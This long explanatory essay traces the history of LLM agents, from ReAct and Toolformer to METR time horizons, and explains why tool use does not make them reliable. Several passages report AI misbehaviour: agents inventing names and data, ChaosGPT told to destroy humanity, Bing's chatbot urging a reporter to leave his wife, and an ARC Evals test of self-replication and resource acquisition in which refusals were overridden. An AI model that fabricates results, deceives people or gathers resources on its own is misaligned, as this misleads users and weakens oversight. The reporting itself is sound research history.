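*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), named for "reasoning" and "acting", had a model write out its reasoning between actions. The model might write that it needs to find a pepper shaker and that one is probably in a cabinet, then go to the first cabinet, read what is there, and reason again. The paper treats this written reasoning as an extra kind of action that adds text to the context but changes nothing in the outside world.

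Yao and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt of their main model, Google's PaLM, instead of training it further. On four benchmarks, they compared reasoning without tools, acting without written reasoning, and doing both. HotpotQA consists of questions that require information from at least two Wikipedia passages, and Fever consists of claims to check against Wikipedia. ALFWorld is a text game about household chores, and WebShop is a simulated online shop with over a million real products.

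| Success rate (%) | HotpotQA | Fever | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning alone | 29.4 | 56.3 | not tested | not tested |
| Acting alone | 25.7 | 58.9 | 45 | 30.1 |
| Both | 27.4 | 60.9 | 71 | 40.0 |

The ALFWorld figures are for the best of six prompts. Combining reasoning and acting beat acting alone on all four benchmarks, and by much more on the two that required long sequences of actions. But on HotpotQA, reasoning without tools did slightly better than the combination.

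Yao and colleagues examined samples of HotpotQA attempts to find out why. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures of reasoning alone and none of the failures of the combined method. But the combined method made more reasoning errors, often by repeating the same thoughts and actions. In another 23% of its failures, a search returned nothing useful and the model had trouble recovering. The best results on both question benchmarks came from starting with one method and switching to the other when the first seemed to be failing.

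Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, dispute that ReAct succeeds on ALFWorld because it alternates reasoning with actions. When they moved all the reasoning in the prompt's worked examples to the beginning, GPT-4's success rate rose from 23% to 43%, and two versions of GPT-3.5 also improved. Performance depended most on how closely the examples resembled the task, and it collapsed when they showed a different kind of chore.

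Their results are less clear for Claude 3 Opus, the model that did best with the original ReAct prompt. Its success rate fell from 57% to 50% when they moved the reasoning, and to 30% when they replaced the reasoning with a stock phrase unrelated to the task. The content of the reasoning may therefore have mattered more for that model. The dispute is about the examples in the prompt. In every version, the model still acted, received a result and chose its next action, so the experiment is not evidence against the loop.

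#### Toolformer (February 2023)

*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) taught a small model when to call a tool, without collecting thousands of human demonstrations. The model wrote its calls in the middle of ordinary text. In a sentence about 400 out of 1,400 participants passing a test, for example, it would write `[Calculator(400 / 1400) →` just before the percentage. When the model wrote the arrow, the software paused it, ran the calculator, inserted `0.29]` and let the model continue.

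To create the training data, Schick and colleagues had the model insert possible tool calls into a large collection of texts, then ran the calls. They kept a call only if its result made the following words easier to predict. To test this, they measured the model's prediction error on those words with the call and its result (*L*⁺), with the call but no result, and with no call. They took the smaller of the last two errors as *L*⁻ and kept the call if *L*⁻ − *L*⁺ was at least as large as a chosen threshold. They then trained the model on the texts with the remaining calls.

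The method worked well for arithmetic. On one set of word problems, the trained model got 40% right with its calculator and 15% with its tools switched off. GPT-3, which was about 25 times larger, got 14%.

Toolformer was not an agent in the sense used here, because it had no loop. Schick and colleagues allowed one call per input, partly to keep the model from calling tools forever. The model also could not use one tool's output as another's input, for example by looking up today's date and then searching for who held an office on that date.

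GPT-4 came out the following month. WebGPT and ReAct had already demonstrated the basic loop, and the missing pieces were mostly practical.

#### Function calling (June 2023)

At first, developers who wanted GPT-4 to use tools had to describe a format in the prompt and hope that the model followed it. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced new versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 trained for this purpose. A developer could describe a function, such as one that takes a city and returns the weather, and the model would detect when a question needed the function and reply with the inputs in JSON. Willison wrote at the time that this was "effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern".

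OpenAI recommended that an agent ask the user for confirmation before sending an email, posting online or buying anything. It also warned that the text a tool returns can contain planted instructions, and mentioned that somebody had already demonstrated such an attack.

#### Control of a screen (October 2024)

Function calling works only if somebody has written a function for the job, and much software has no convenient way for other programs to control it. The computer use feature that Anthropic released with the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet avoided this problem by letting the model operate software through a screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person does. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* describes this as making the model fit the tools, whereas developers had previously made tools to fit the model.

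The loop is the same when a model operates a computer, except that many of the results are pictures. The harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model. The model works out how many pixels across and down the cursor has to go, and requests a click at that point. The harness performs the click and takes another screenshot. Willison (2024) pointed out in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* that the developer has to supply the computer. Anthropic trained the model on only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and its researchers were surprised by how quickly the skill carried over to other software.

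At first, Claude completed only 14.9% of the tasks on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, or 22.0% when allowed more steps. People generally score 70–75%. Claude saw the screen as a series of still images, so it could miss a notification that appeared only briefly. While Anthropic was filming a demonstration, Claude accidentally stopped the screen recording and lost all the footage.

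#### The Model Context Protocol (November 2024)

By late 2024, developers often had to write separate code to connect each tool to each harness. Connecting ten harnesses to a hundred tools could mean writing a thousand connections. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for these connections, so each harness and each tool needs to support only the protocol.

The supplier of a tool runs a program called an MCP server, which sends the harness a list of the tools it offers. The harness presents these tools to the model like any others, each with a name, a description and typed inputs. It then forwards the model's calls to the server and returns the results. The weather tool in Bolin's example comes from such a server. The server can also change its list while an agent is working. In Codex, a new list changes the beginning of the context, which makes the cache useless.

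## What went wrong with the agents built on GPT-4?

AutoGPT came out on March 30, 2023, sixteen days after GPT-4, and a similar program called BabyAGI followed on April 2. Their release amounted to a natural experiment on whether tools and a loop are enough to make a language model useful on its own. AutoGPT had a loop, a web browser and the ability to read and write files, as many later agents do, so it should have worked if these were enough.

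### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, wrote AutoGPT. The user gave the agent a name, a role and an objective, and GPT-4 did the planning. In an example from Understanding AI, the user asked for a seven-day meal plan. The program first prompted GPT-4 to turn the request into a to-do list, with items such as researching healthy meal plans and writing the recipes to a file. It then prompted GPT-4 to work through the items one at a time. BabyAGI, by Yohei Nakajima, worked in much the same way. According to *Igniting Language Intelligence* (2023), a survey of language agents, BabyAGI also had a memory of stored text that it could search by meaning.

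Both programs spread within days. AutoGPT became the top trending project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and people tried it on software development, market research and podcast outlines. One user set up a version called ChaosGPT and gave it the goal of destroying humanity. It reportedly researched nuclear weapons and posted disparaging tweets about people. Richards's company raised $12 million in October 2023, after the excitement had largely passed.

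GPT-4 usually wrote a reasonable to-do list and sometimes completed a few items. But it often made a small mistake early on and failed to correct it, and its work became more confused as it continued. One early reviewer complained that BabyAGI kept changing the first task on its list instead of starting the second. AutoGPT also tended to repeat the same subtask indefinitely, and users paid for every repetition. OpenAI charged at least $0.03 per thousand input tokens for GPT-4, so fifty steps with 4,000 input tokens each cost at least $6 in total. Avram Piltch, who reviewed AutoGPT for Tom's Hardware, thought it "might be too autonomous to be useful" because it did not ask users to clarify what they wanted.

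### Three controlled tests

Reviews cover whatever their writers happened to try. Three research groups tested GPT-4 agents more systematically that year.

For *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of several kinds of website, including an online shop, a discussion forum and a site for managing software projects. They wrote 812 tasks, such as finding out when the user last bought shampoo or deleting a scammer's reviews. For tasks that changed a site, they checked the outcome, such as whether the right post now existed, so an agent could take any route to the goal. At each step, the agent received the goal, a text version of the current page and its previous action, and it could take up to 30 steps.

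The best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of the tasks in WebArena. Five computer science students tried a sample of 170 tasks and completed 78.24%, taking just under two minutes per task on average. GPT-4 was also inconsistent. Many tasks were variations on a template, and GPT-4 completed every variation for only four of the 61 templates in one analysis. Steel.dev, a website that tracks published results, now lists a top WebArena score of 74.3%. The best agents complete 62.3% of the tasks in a newer benchmark, *WebArena-Pro* (2026).

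For *GAIA* (2023), Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues collected 466 questions that are simple in principle but tedious to answer. One of the hardest starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The solver has to identify the one who looks smaller, find the other members of that astronaut's training group, and work out which of them spent the least time in space. Each question has one short answer, and its difficulty level depends roughly on how many steps and tools a person needed to answer it.

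Mialon and colleagues tested GPT-4 alone, AutoGPT running on GPT-4, and GPT-4 with plugins (add-on tools such as a web browser or a calculator). AutoGPT chose its own tools, but a person picked GPT-4's plugins for each question. The last column below is an average weighted by the number of questions at each level.

| Correct answers (%) | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1 | 2.6 | 0 | 4 |
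| AutoGPT | 14.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins | 30.3 | 9.7 | 0 | 15 |
| People | 93.9 | 91.8 | 87.3 | 92 |

AutoGPT's tools and loop therefore added almost nothing overall, and on Level 2 AutoGPT did worse than GPT-4 alone. It was also slower than people, averaging 7.6 minutes on Level 1 questions compared with their 6.8. One of the researchers worked for AutoGPT, so the test was not hostile to it. Mialon and colleagues suspected that the way AutoGPT prompted GPT-4 was partly responsible for the poor results. By 2025, Claude Opus 4 was answering 64.8% of GAIA's 165 public questions correctly, according to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025).

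ARC Evals, a research organisation now called METR, was more interested in whether agents could become dangerous. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) tested whether agents could acquire money and computing power, copy themselves to new machines and adapt to setbacks. The researchers built three agents on GPT-4 and one on an early version of Claude. All four could run commands on a computer, and three could also browse the web and delegate work to copies of themselves. A person watched each run and overrode refusals, but generally did not help with the task.

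Four agents each attempted the same 12 tasks. Of the 48 runs, nine succeeded and three succeeded partially. All four agents found a password stored on the computer, but none could count the dogs in a picture or set up a usable Bitcoin wallet. The best agent, which ran on the released version of GPT-4 and could delegate, completed four tasks. Kinniment and colleagues did not report a human score. They chose tasks they thought were easier than surviving independently on the internet, and concluded that these agents were far from able to do this.

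### How the agents failed

The failures in these tests fall into six overlapping kinds. Some of the examples below come from the Claude agent, which made mistakes similar to those of the GPT-4 agents.

Agents lost track of the goal, or of a detail it depended on. In one run of more than a hundred actions, a GPT-4 agent had to obtain a Harvard student's login details with a deceptive email. The student had consented, and the researchers intercepted any emails. The agent delegated the background research to a copy of itself but did not mention Harvard, so the copy researched someone else with the same name, and the agent tailored its email to that person.

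The agents misused their tools. GPT-4 tried to use a file-summarising command on a web address, and the researchers had to add a line to the instructions to rule this out. When asked to write a simple agent program, one GPT-4 agent included in its answer the marker that the harness used to detect the end of a command, which cut the answer off.

The agents misread results. When a WebArena task asked for the best-selling product of 2022, GPT-4 took the answer from a list on the store's administration homepage. That list covered recent purchases, so the agent needed to generate a separate sales report. The Claude agent made a similar mistake when it wrote a program to place a phone call. The phone service rejected the request as unauthorised because the program had never sent the password, but the agent concluded that its account details were invalid and gave up.

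Agents also invented results. The Claude agent had to find two people who had recently joined a company. It browsed the company's website and reported two names with email addresses, none of which appeared on the page. A pre-release version of GPT-4, faced with the picture of dogs, set out to train its own image recognition system on a dataset it made up.

The agents did not notice some of their errors. One task was to make a program restart automatically if it stopped. Two GPT-4 agents failed because they did not start cron, a standard utility that runs commands on a schedule. A quick test would have shown that the program did not restart. The Claude agent tried to test its solution, but it used a command that would have shut down the agent itself if its harness had been running on that machine.

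Finally, agents stopped too early or not at all. In WebArena, GPT-4 wrongly declared 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible when its instructions allowed for that answer. In the ARC Evals study, the pre-release GPT-4 had to look up the number of votes in Austria's 2022 presidential election. It didn't scroll far enough down the Wikipedia page and decided to wait for the results, although the election was already over. Other agents repeated themselves. One WebArena agent kept typing "DMV area" into a search box until it ran out of steps, even though the page text showed that the words were already there. For one of the agents in the ARC Evals study, more than half of the uncompleted tasks ended in a repetitive loop.

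GPT-4 recovered from some mistakes, especially after an informative error message. One agent tried to run a phone-call program with the command `python`, got an error because the computer had no such command, switched to `python3` and completed the call. In a GAIA question about the film *Goldfinger*, GPT-4 searched for the colour of an object in the final scene, read the results, and then searched for the colour of the parachute. GPT-4 could use feedback to correct itself, but not reliably enough for long tasks, where an uncorrected mistake has more time to cause others.

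Zhou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training on conversations may explain some of this. A chatbot mainly has to respond to what it is given, so it gets little practice at exploring. Small differences in wording also rarely matter in a conversation, but on a web page they can show whether the last action worked. They did not test this hypothesis.

### Were the harnesses to blame?

GPT-4 may have been a better agent than these tests suggest, held back by crude harnesses. There is good evidence for this. In WebArena, removing an instruction to answer "N/A" if the agent believed a task was impossible raised GPT-4's score from 11.70% to the 14.41% reported above. The harness also showed the model only its most recent action, so an agent stuck in a loop had no full record of what it had already tried. On GAIA, GPT-4 with tools chosen by a person did three times as well as AutoGPT.

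With later harnesses, models of GPT-4's generation scored well above the original 14.41% on WebArena. *WebOperator* (2025) lists scores of 15.0% and 35.5% for GPT-4 in two harnesses, and 45.7% for GPT-4 Turbo in a harness called AgentOccam.

But better harnesses did not close the gap with people, who completed 78% of the tasks. Developers also had more time to work on the later harnesses and could design them for WebArena, whereas someone using AutoGPT in April 2023 wanted help with whatever task came up.

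Newer models also seem to have helped. *CI4A* (2026) reports that AgentOccam scored 69.2% on a rebuilt version of the WebArena sites, while WebArena's basic harness scored only 26.4%. Both used GPT-5, according to Wizwand's *Autonomous Web Navigation on WebArena (refactored)*, so the basic harness was a serious handicap even for a much newer model. AgentOccam scored over 20 points higher with GPT-5 than it had with GPT-4 Turbo on the original sites. This comparison is rough because the two versions of the sites differ.

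The ARC Evals study also hints that the model mattered. The released GPT-4 completed four tasks with the delegating harness, while the pre-release version completed one with nearly the same harness. Kinniment and colleagues think this may show that further training can improve an agent even when the training isn't aimed at these tasks. But the difference could have other causes, because the pre-release version also had a shorter context window and each agent attempted each task only once.

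None of the three tests shows the most that GPT-4 could have done. Kinniment and colleagues say their results set no upper limit, and they were confident that somebody could build a much better browsing tool. They describe their agents as typical of what people could build with moderate effort from public techniques. The study is therefore a reasonable guide to what users could expect in 2023, but it shows little about how much of the failure was due to GPT-4 itself.

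The scores are also approximate. *WebArena Verified*, a later audit of all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and repaired faulty checks. These faults could have raised or lowered GPT-4's score, but they can hardly explain the 64-point gap, because the students worked on tasks from the same set.

A better harness might have fixed some of these failures. A harness can easily detect that an agent has typed the same search five times, and it can repeat the goal at every step. It is much harder to write ordinary software that recognises an invented employee or a sales list for the wrong period. In both cases, the page in the model's context did not contain the answer, and the model answered anyway instead of looking elsewhere.

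## Why do tools not make an agent reliable?

A calculator always adds correctly, but an agent that uses one can still get the wrong answer, because the model has to recognise that the task needs a sum, enter the right numbers, and use the result correctly. A long task requires many such choices, and the agents of 2023 often failed because of one early mistake that they never corrected.

### How small error rates add up

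Suppose a task has *n* steps and the agent gets each step right with probability *q*. If the steps are independent and a single wrong step ruins the task, the chance of success is *q*ⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would then complete a 100-step task only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0% |
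| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.8% | 98% | 82% | 14% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

To succeed 80% of the time over 100 steps, the agent needs a per-step success rate of *q* = 0.8^(1/100), or about 0.998. That allows roughly one wrong step in 450.

More encouragingly, the same formula shows that a small gain in per-step reliability can greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can complete. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for the number of steps an agent can complete at a required success rate *s*, which is ln(*s*)/ln(*q*). At a required rate of 50%, an agent with *q* = 0.99 manages about 69 steps and one with *q* = 0.999 manages about 693, ten times as many, although a test of single steps would barely distinguish the two.

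Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, drew a much more pessimistic conclusion. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) defines *e* as the probability that any one token takes an answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which approaches zero as the answer gets longer. He calls language models that work token by token "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that with *e* at 1%, the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens. Agents routinely produce thousands of tokens, so at that rate they would practically never succeed.

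The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about the assumptions. Miranda lists three: every token has the same risk of error, the errors are independent, and no error can be undone. LeCun presented independence as an assumption in his slides for a September 2025 talk, according to the trade publication PPC Land, and he called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. For agents, though, the most doubtful assumption is that no error can be undone.

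### What recovery changes

Suppose the agent notices and repairs a share *c* of its errors before they do harm. A step then ruins the task only if the agent makes an error and fails to repair it, which has probability (1 − *q*)(1 − *c*). With *q* = 0.95 and no repairs, the agent completes 100 steps less than 1% of the time. If it repairs nine errors out of ten, the chance that a step ruins the task falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the success rate over 100 steps rises to 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%.

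Making a tenth as many errors in the first place would have the same effect. Noticing errors can therefore matter as much as avoiding them, and it may be easier. A programmer who forgets a bracket needs little skill to fix it once the error message gives the line number.

Miranda suggests a model in which the agent can also recover later. At every step, an agent on track has probability *a* of going off track, and an agent off track has probability *r* of getting back. Over a long task, the chance of being on track settles at *r*/(*a* + *r*) instead of falling to zero. If *a* is 5% and *r* is 45%, it settles at 90%, whether the task has a hundred steps or ten thousand. Miranda offers this as a hypothesis to test against LeCun's formula and reports no measurements.

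How much an agent's intermediate mistakes matter depends partly on the task. An agent repairing a program can make twenty bad edits and still succeed, because only the final version matters, but if it sends a customer twenty emails, a mistake in any of them reaches the customer.

Recovery also depends on the kind of error. Suppose four out of five errors produce an error message, which the agent always deals with correctly, while the fifth produces no sign of trouble. Then *c* is 0.8, and with *q* = 0.95 the agent still completes 100 steps only 37% of the time. The agent already fixes every visible error, so to recover more often it would need a way to make the silent ones visible, such as a test that checks the result. The 2023 agent that reported two invented employees had made a silent error.

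Telling a model to check its own work adds another step that can fail. Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running total and to recheck it before adding anything new. Google's Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the checking used so many tokens that they ran out of context window sooner and then did much worse. Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which reasoned at length before each answer, hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check itself. A test suite or a proof checker gives more dependable feedback, though the model still has to act on it.

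### How one mistake leads to the next

The calculations so far use a fixed error rate for the agent. But a mistake changes the situation the agent faces next, and the agent may be worse at handling the new situation. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) analysed this problem for imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's actions.

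One test used Super Tux Kart, a racing game with a track that floats in space. A person drove some laps, and a program learned to predict the steering from the image on the screen. Good drivers stay near the middle of the track, so the recordings contained few examples of how to get back from the edge. When the program drifted a little to one side, it reached positions it had hardly seen in training, steered badly, and often fell off. Recording more laps did not help, because the laps were nearly all alike.

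Let *T* be the number of steps and ε the probability that the program departs from the expert's choice in situations the expert would encounter. If each step adds a penalty of at most one unit, the program's expected total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as *T*²ε. *T* is squared because the program has about *T* opportunities to make its first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to *T* steps. Ross and colleagues point out that the penalty does grow this fast in some problems.

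The bound is much better if the program has the same low error rate in the situations that it gets itself into. The extra cost is then at most *uT*ε, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If an expert could get back on course within a few steps, *u* stays small however long the task is. With ε at 0.1%, *T* at 100 and *u* at 3, the quadratic bound is 10 units and the linear one is 0.3. If one mistake can ruin everything that follows, *u* can be as large as *T*, which makes the two bounds equal.

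To get the lower error rate, Ross and colleagues used a method called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It has four steps:

1. Train the program on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the program drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have the expert supply the right action for each of those situations.
4. Add these examples to the training data, retrain the program, and repeat.

After 15 rounds of DAgger, the program no longer fell off the track in the kart game. In a Super Mario game, programs trained only on an expert's play often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger gave the program examples of how to get unstuck.

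In a third test, a program read handwritten words letter by letter and used each guess to help identify the next letter, which is a little like generating text. DAgger helped less here, raising accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. Ross and colleagues note that the previous letter was only a small part of the program's input. A language model is worse off as an agent because, after fifty tool calls, much of its context is its own text and the results of its actions.

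Pretraining is also a form of imitation learning, because the model learns to continue text that people wrote. Understanding AI suggests that AutoGPT and BabyAGI went off course much as the kart did. It gives the same explanation for a February 2023 conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, declared its love for a reporter and urged him to leave his wife. The conversation lasted over two hours and moved far from anything in the training data. Microsoft responded by limiting chats to five rounds. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on an analogy with the kart experiments, not on a test of GPT-4.

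DAgger itself does not transfer easily to language models. One person can correct a kart that drifts left or right, but a language model can go wrong in too many ways for people to correct them all. Developers needed automatic feedback, which became an important part of training later agents.

### Do models copy their own mistakes?

Sinha and colleagues tested more directly whether errors in a language model's context cause further errors. They gave each model a dictionary that matched common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first turn right. But in the first experiment, where the models had to answer without reasoning first, even the best one, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, had less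 than a 50% chance of still being error-free after 15 turns.

The accuracy of single turns also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number, even to a wrong total, so old errors carried forward do not by themselves explain the fall. They considered whether the context might have become too long, or whether the earlier errors in it might have made new ones more likely.

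To separate the effect of length from that of earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. Some smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when every earlier answer was correct, so length alone lowered their accuracy. But accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning and suspect that it comes from pretraining, since a natural continuation of a text full of mistakes is another mistake.

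Larger models were more accurate over long histories. Those with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but even they got worse as errors accumulated. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer, however, were about as accurate after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to get the answer right instead of continuing the pattern, or because the software removed their earlier reasoning from the context.

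Removing old turns from the context also helped the models that did not reason. A harness could similarly delete failed attempts, but the running total is an unusually easy case because only the latest total matters. An agent debugging a program needs a record of what it has already tried, or it may try the same thing again.

Self-conditioning is harder to measure in realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that something similar had happened in roughly 20% of those on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. These figures are rough because they include failures in which the agent repeated an action or misjudged its progress, and an agent can do either without copying an earlier mistake.

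The same researchers also provide some of the best evidence against LeCun's pessimism. They measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single answer while staying at least 80% accurate. OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and at most about six for several large models that had to answer immediately. To do this without correcting any errors, GPT-5 would need an error rate of about one in 10,000 steps, and a lower rate per token if a step took several tokens. LeCun has accepted that training can reduce *e*, though not to zero, but a task of any given length only requires *e* to be low enough.

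However, reasoning does not make the error rate constant. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave a small Qwen3 model chains of simple calculations, with reasoning switched on. Each chain had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. In the first experiment, the model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Three repetitions with new chains, one of them on an OpenAI model, gave similar results. In a follow-up experiment, most of the effect on the Qwen3 model came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens. An agent that does a short job reliably may therefore do it less well as the first part of a longer job.

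### What tools add to the risk

Tools remove some sources of error and introduce others. A model with a command line can run a program instead of guessing what it will print, but it has to choose the right tool, supply the right inputs and interpret the output correctly. If it does each of these correctly 99% of the time, a single tool call succeeds 97% of the time, and a sequence of 30 calls succeeds only 40% of the time. Accurate output can also mislead an agent, as when GPT-4 mistook a sales list covering a different period for an annual ranking.

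Action tools also limit recovery, because an agent cannot undo some of its actions. An agent that gets 95% of its steps right and repairs nine out of ten errors completes a 100-step task 61% of the time. If five of those steps are irreversible, it cannot repair errors in them, and its success rate falls to 48%.

In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) studied how sequences of tool calls go wrong, using data from Toolathlon, a benchmark with 604 tools for programs such as Gmail, Notion and online shop software. The data cover three runs by each of 22 models on each of 108 tasks, which take about 20 rounds of tool calls on average. Of the 2,286 model-task pairs with three complete runs, 12.5% succeeded every time and 65% failed every time. In the other 515, the same model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed at the same task.

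For each task, Lee identified the usual tools, meaning those that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by models from other families. Lee then scored each run by its overlap with that set. The score is the number of tools in both sets divided by the number in either, so it falls if the agent leaves out a usual tool or adds an unusual one. When a model succeeded on some runs of a task and failed on others, its successful runs scored 0.06 higher on average, a modest but statistically solid difference. The successful runs were closer to the usual set in about 60% of these cases.

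Lee found no significant difference between successful and failed runs in their first half, and a clear one only near the end. A call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual after an unusual call than after a usual one. When a tool failed, agents called the same tool again about 47% of the time, about equally often in successful and failed runs.

Lee interprets this as gradual drift that causes failure. The timing is also consistent with the reverse, in which an agent already in difficulty for some other reason tries unusual tools to recover. Several unusual calls in a row could also be harmless, because another route to the goal may require them. Lee acknowledges that the study is observational and that an unmeasured factor could affect both the choice of tools and the outcome.

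If the interpretation is right, a harness could restart runs that stray too far. Lee estimates that restarting the lowest-scoring third of runs three quarters of the way through would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. The estimate comes from a statistical model, and nobody restarted any agents to check it. A restart would also have to undo whatever the first attempt had changed. Lee's claim that more capable models alone will not make agents reliable goes beyond the evidence, because the main comparison is between runs of the same model and cannot show whether a better model would drift less.

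### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

All these mechanisms affect how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. METR measures this with time horizons. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a simple rule could explain METR's data: the agent has the same chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human.

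This is the *q*ⁿ formula with minutes in place of steps. The chance of success decays exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is the half-life. If the horizon is *H*, the agent completes a task of length *t* with probability 2^(−*t*/*H*), so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

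For any other success rate *p*, the horizon under this rule is *H* multiplied by ln(*p*)/ln(0.5). The 80% horizon should be about 0.32 of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so by the rule its 80% horizon should have been 19 minutes, and METR estimated 15. Ord thought this was close enough given how noisy the data were. He took it as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that all have to go right, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

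The assumption of a constant failure rate fits less well across models. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant rate predicts a factor of about three. Agents therefore failed on short tasks more often than a constant rate would imply.

Repeated runs are a more revealing test. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every minute of every task carried the same independent risk of failure, GPT-5's chance of success would range from 63% on the shortest of these tasks to 40% on the longest. Over six runs, METR's usual number, the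 results would then be the same every time on only about one task in 25, whereas METR saw this on about two in three.

The same pattern appears across METR's data. Zhao cites an analysis in which 83% of sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Much of what looks like random failure therefore comes from differences between tasks. GPT-5 presumably lacked something it needed for the tasks it never solved, and running it again would not have helped.

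Mixing easy and hard tasks also changes the shape of the curve. Suppose an agent completes half of all one-hour tasks with 90% probability and the other half with 10%, for an average of 50%. If each two-hour task consists of two one-hour tasks of the same difficulty, the agent completes 81% of the easy ones and 1% of the hard ones. The average is 41%, compared with the 25% that a single constant rate would give. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote.

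In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* after seeing a new analysis of METR's data. The analysis fitted the curve exp(−(*t*/λ)^*k*), where λ sets the scale. The risk of failure is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is less than 1. All the models had a *k* below 1, mostly around 0.6, and people had about 0.37. Ord concluded that an agent that survives the start of a task becomes less likely to fail at each later point.

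Zhao shows that this conclusion does not follow. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce exactly the same curve, and so can a mixture of tasks in which the risk rises. Zhao reanalysed METR's data using repeated runs, which provide more information, and found no sign of a falling risk and, for some of the strongest models, signs of a rising one. But that analysis has to assume that the first hour of a long task is no harder than a one-hour task, and Zhao's own experiments show that such an assumption can fail. Whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they work through a task is still an open question.

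The choice of curve makes a large difference for anyone who needs high reliability. The table applies both of Ord's models to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using its 50% horizon of 59 minutes and, for the model with a falling rate, the typical *k* of 0.6.

| Required success rate | Constant rate | Falling rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
| 99% | 51 seconds | 3 seconds |

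METR's measured 80% horizon of 15 minutes lies between the two predictions. METR does not report a 99% horizon for comparison because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Ord now calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

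## How much did agents improve from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet?

METR estimates that an agent running on GPT-4 had a 50% chance of completing a software task that takes a skilled person three and a half minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out just under two years later, had the same chance on tasks that take an hour, about 17 times as long. Over the same period, scores rose steeply for fixing bugs in real programs and more slowly for operating a desktop computer.

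### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest around 30 hours. Five of them give an idea of the range:

| Time for a person | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
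| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
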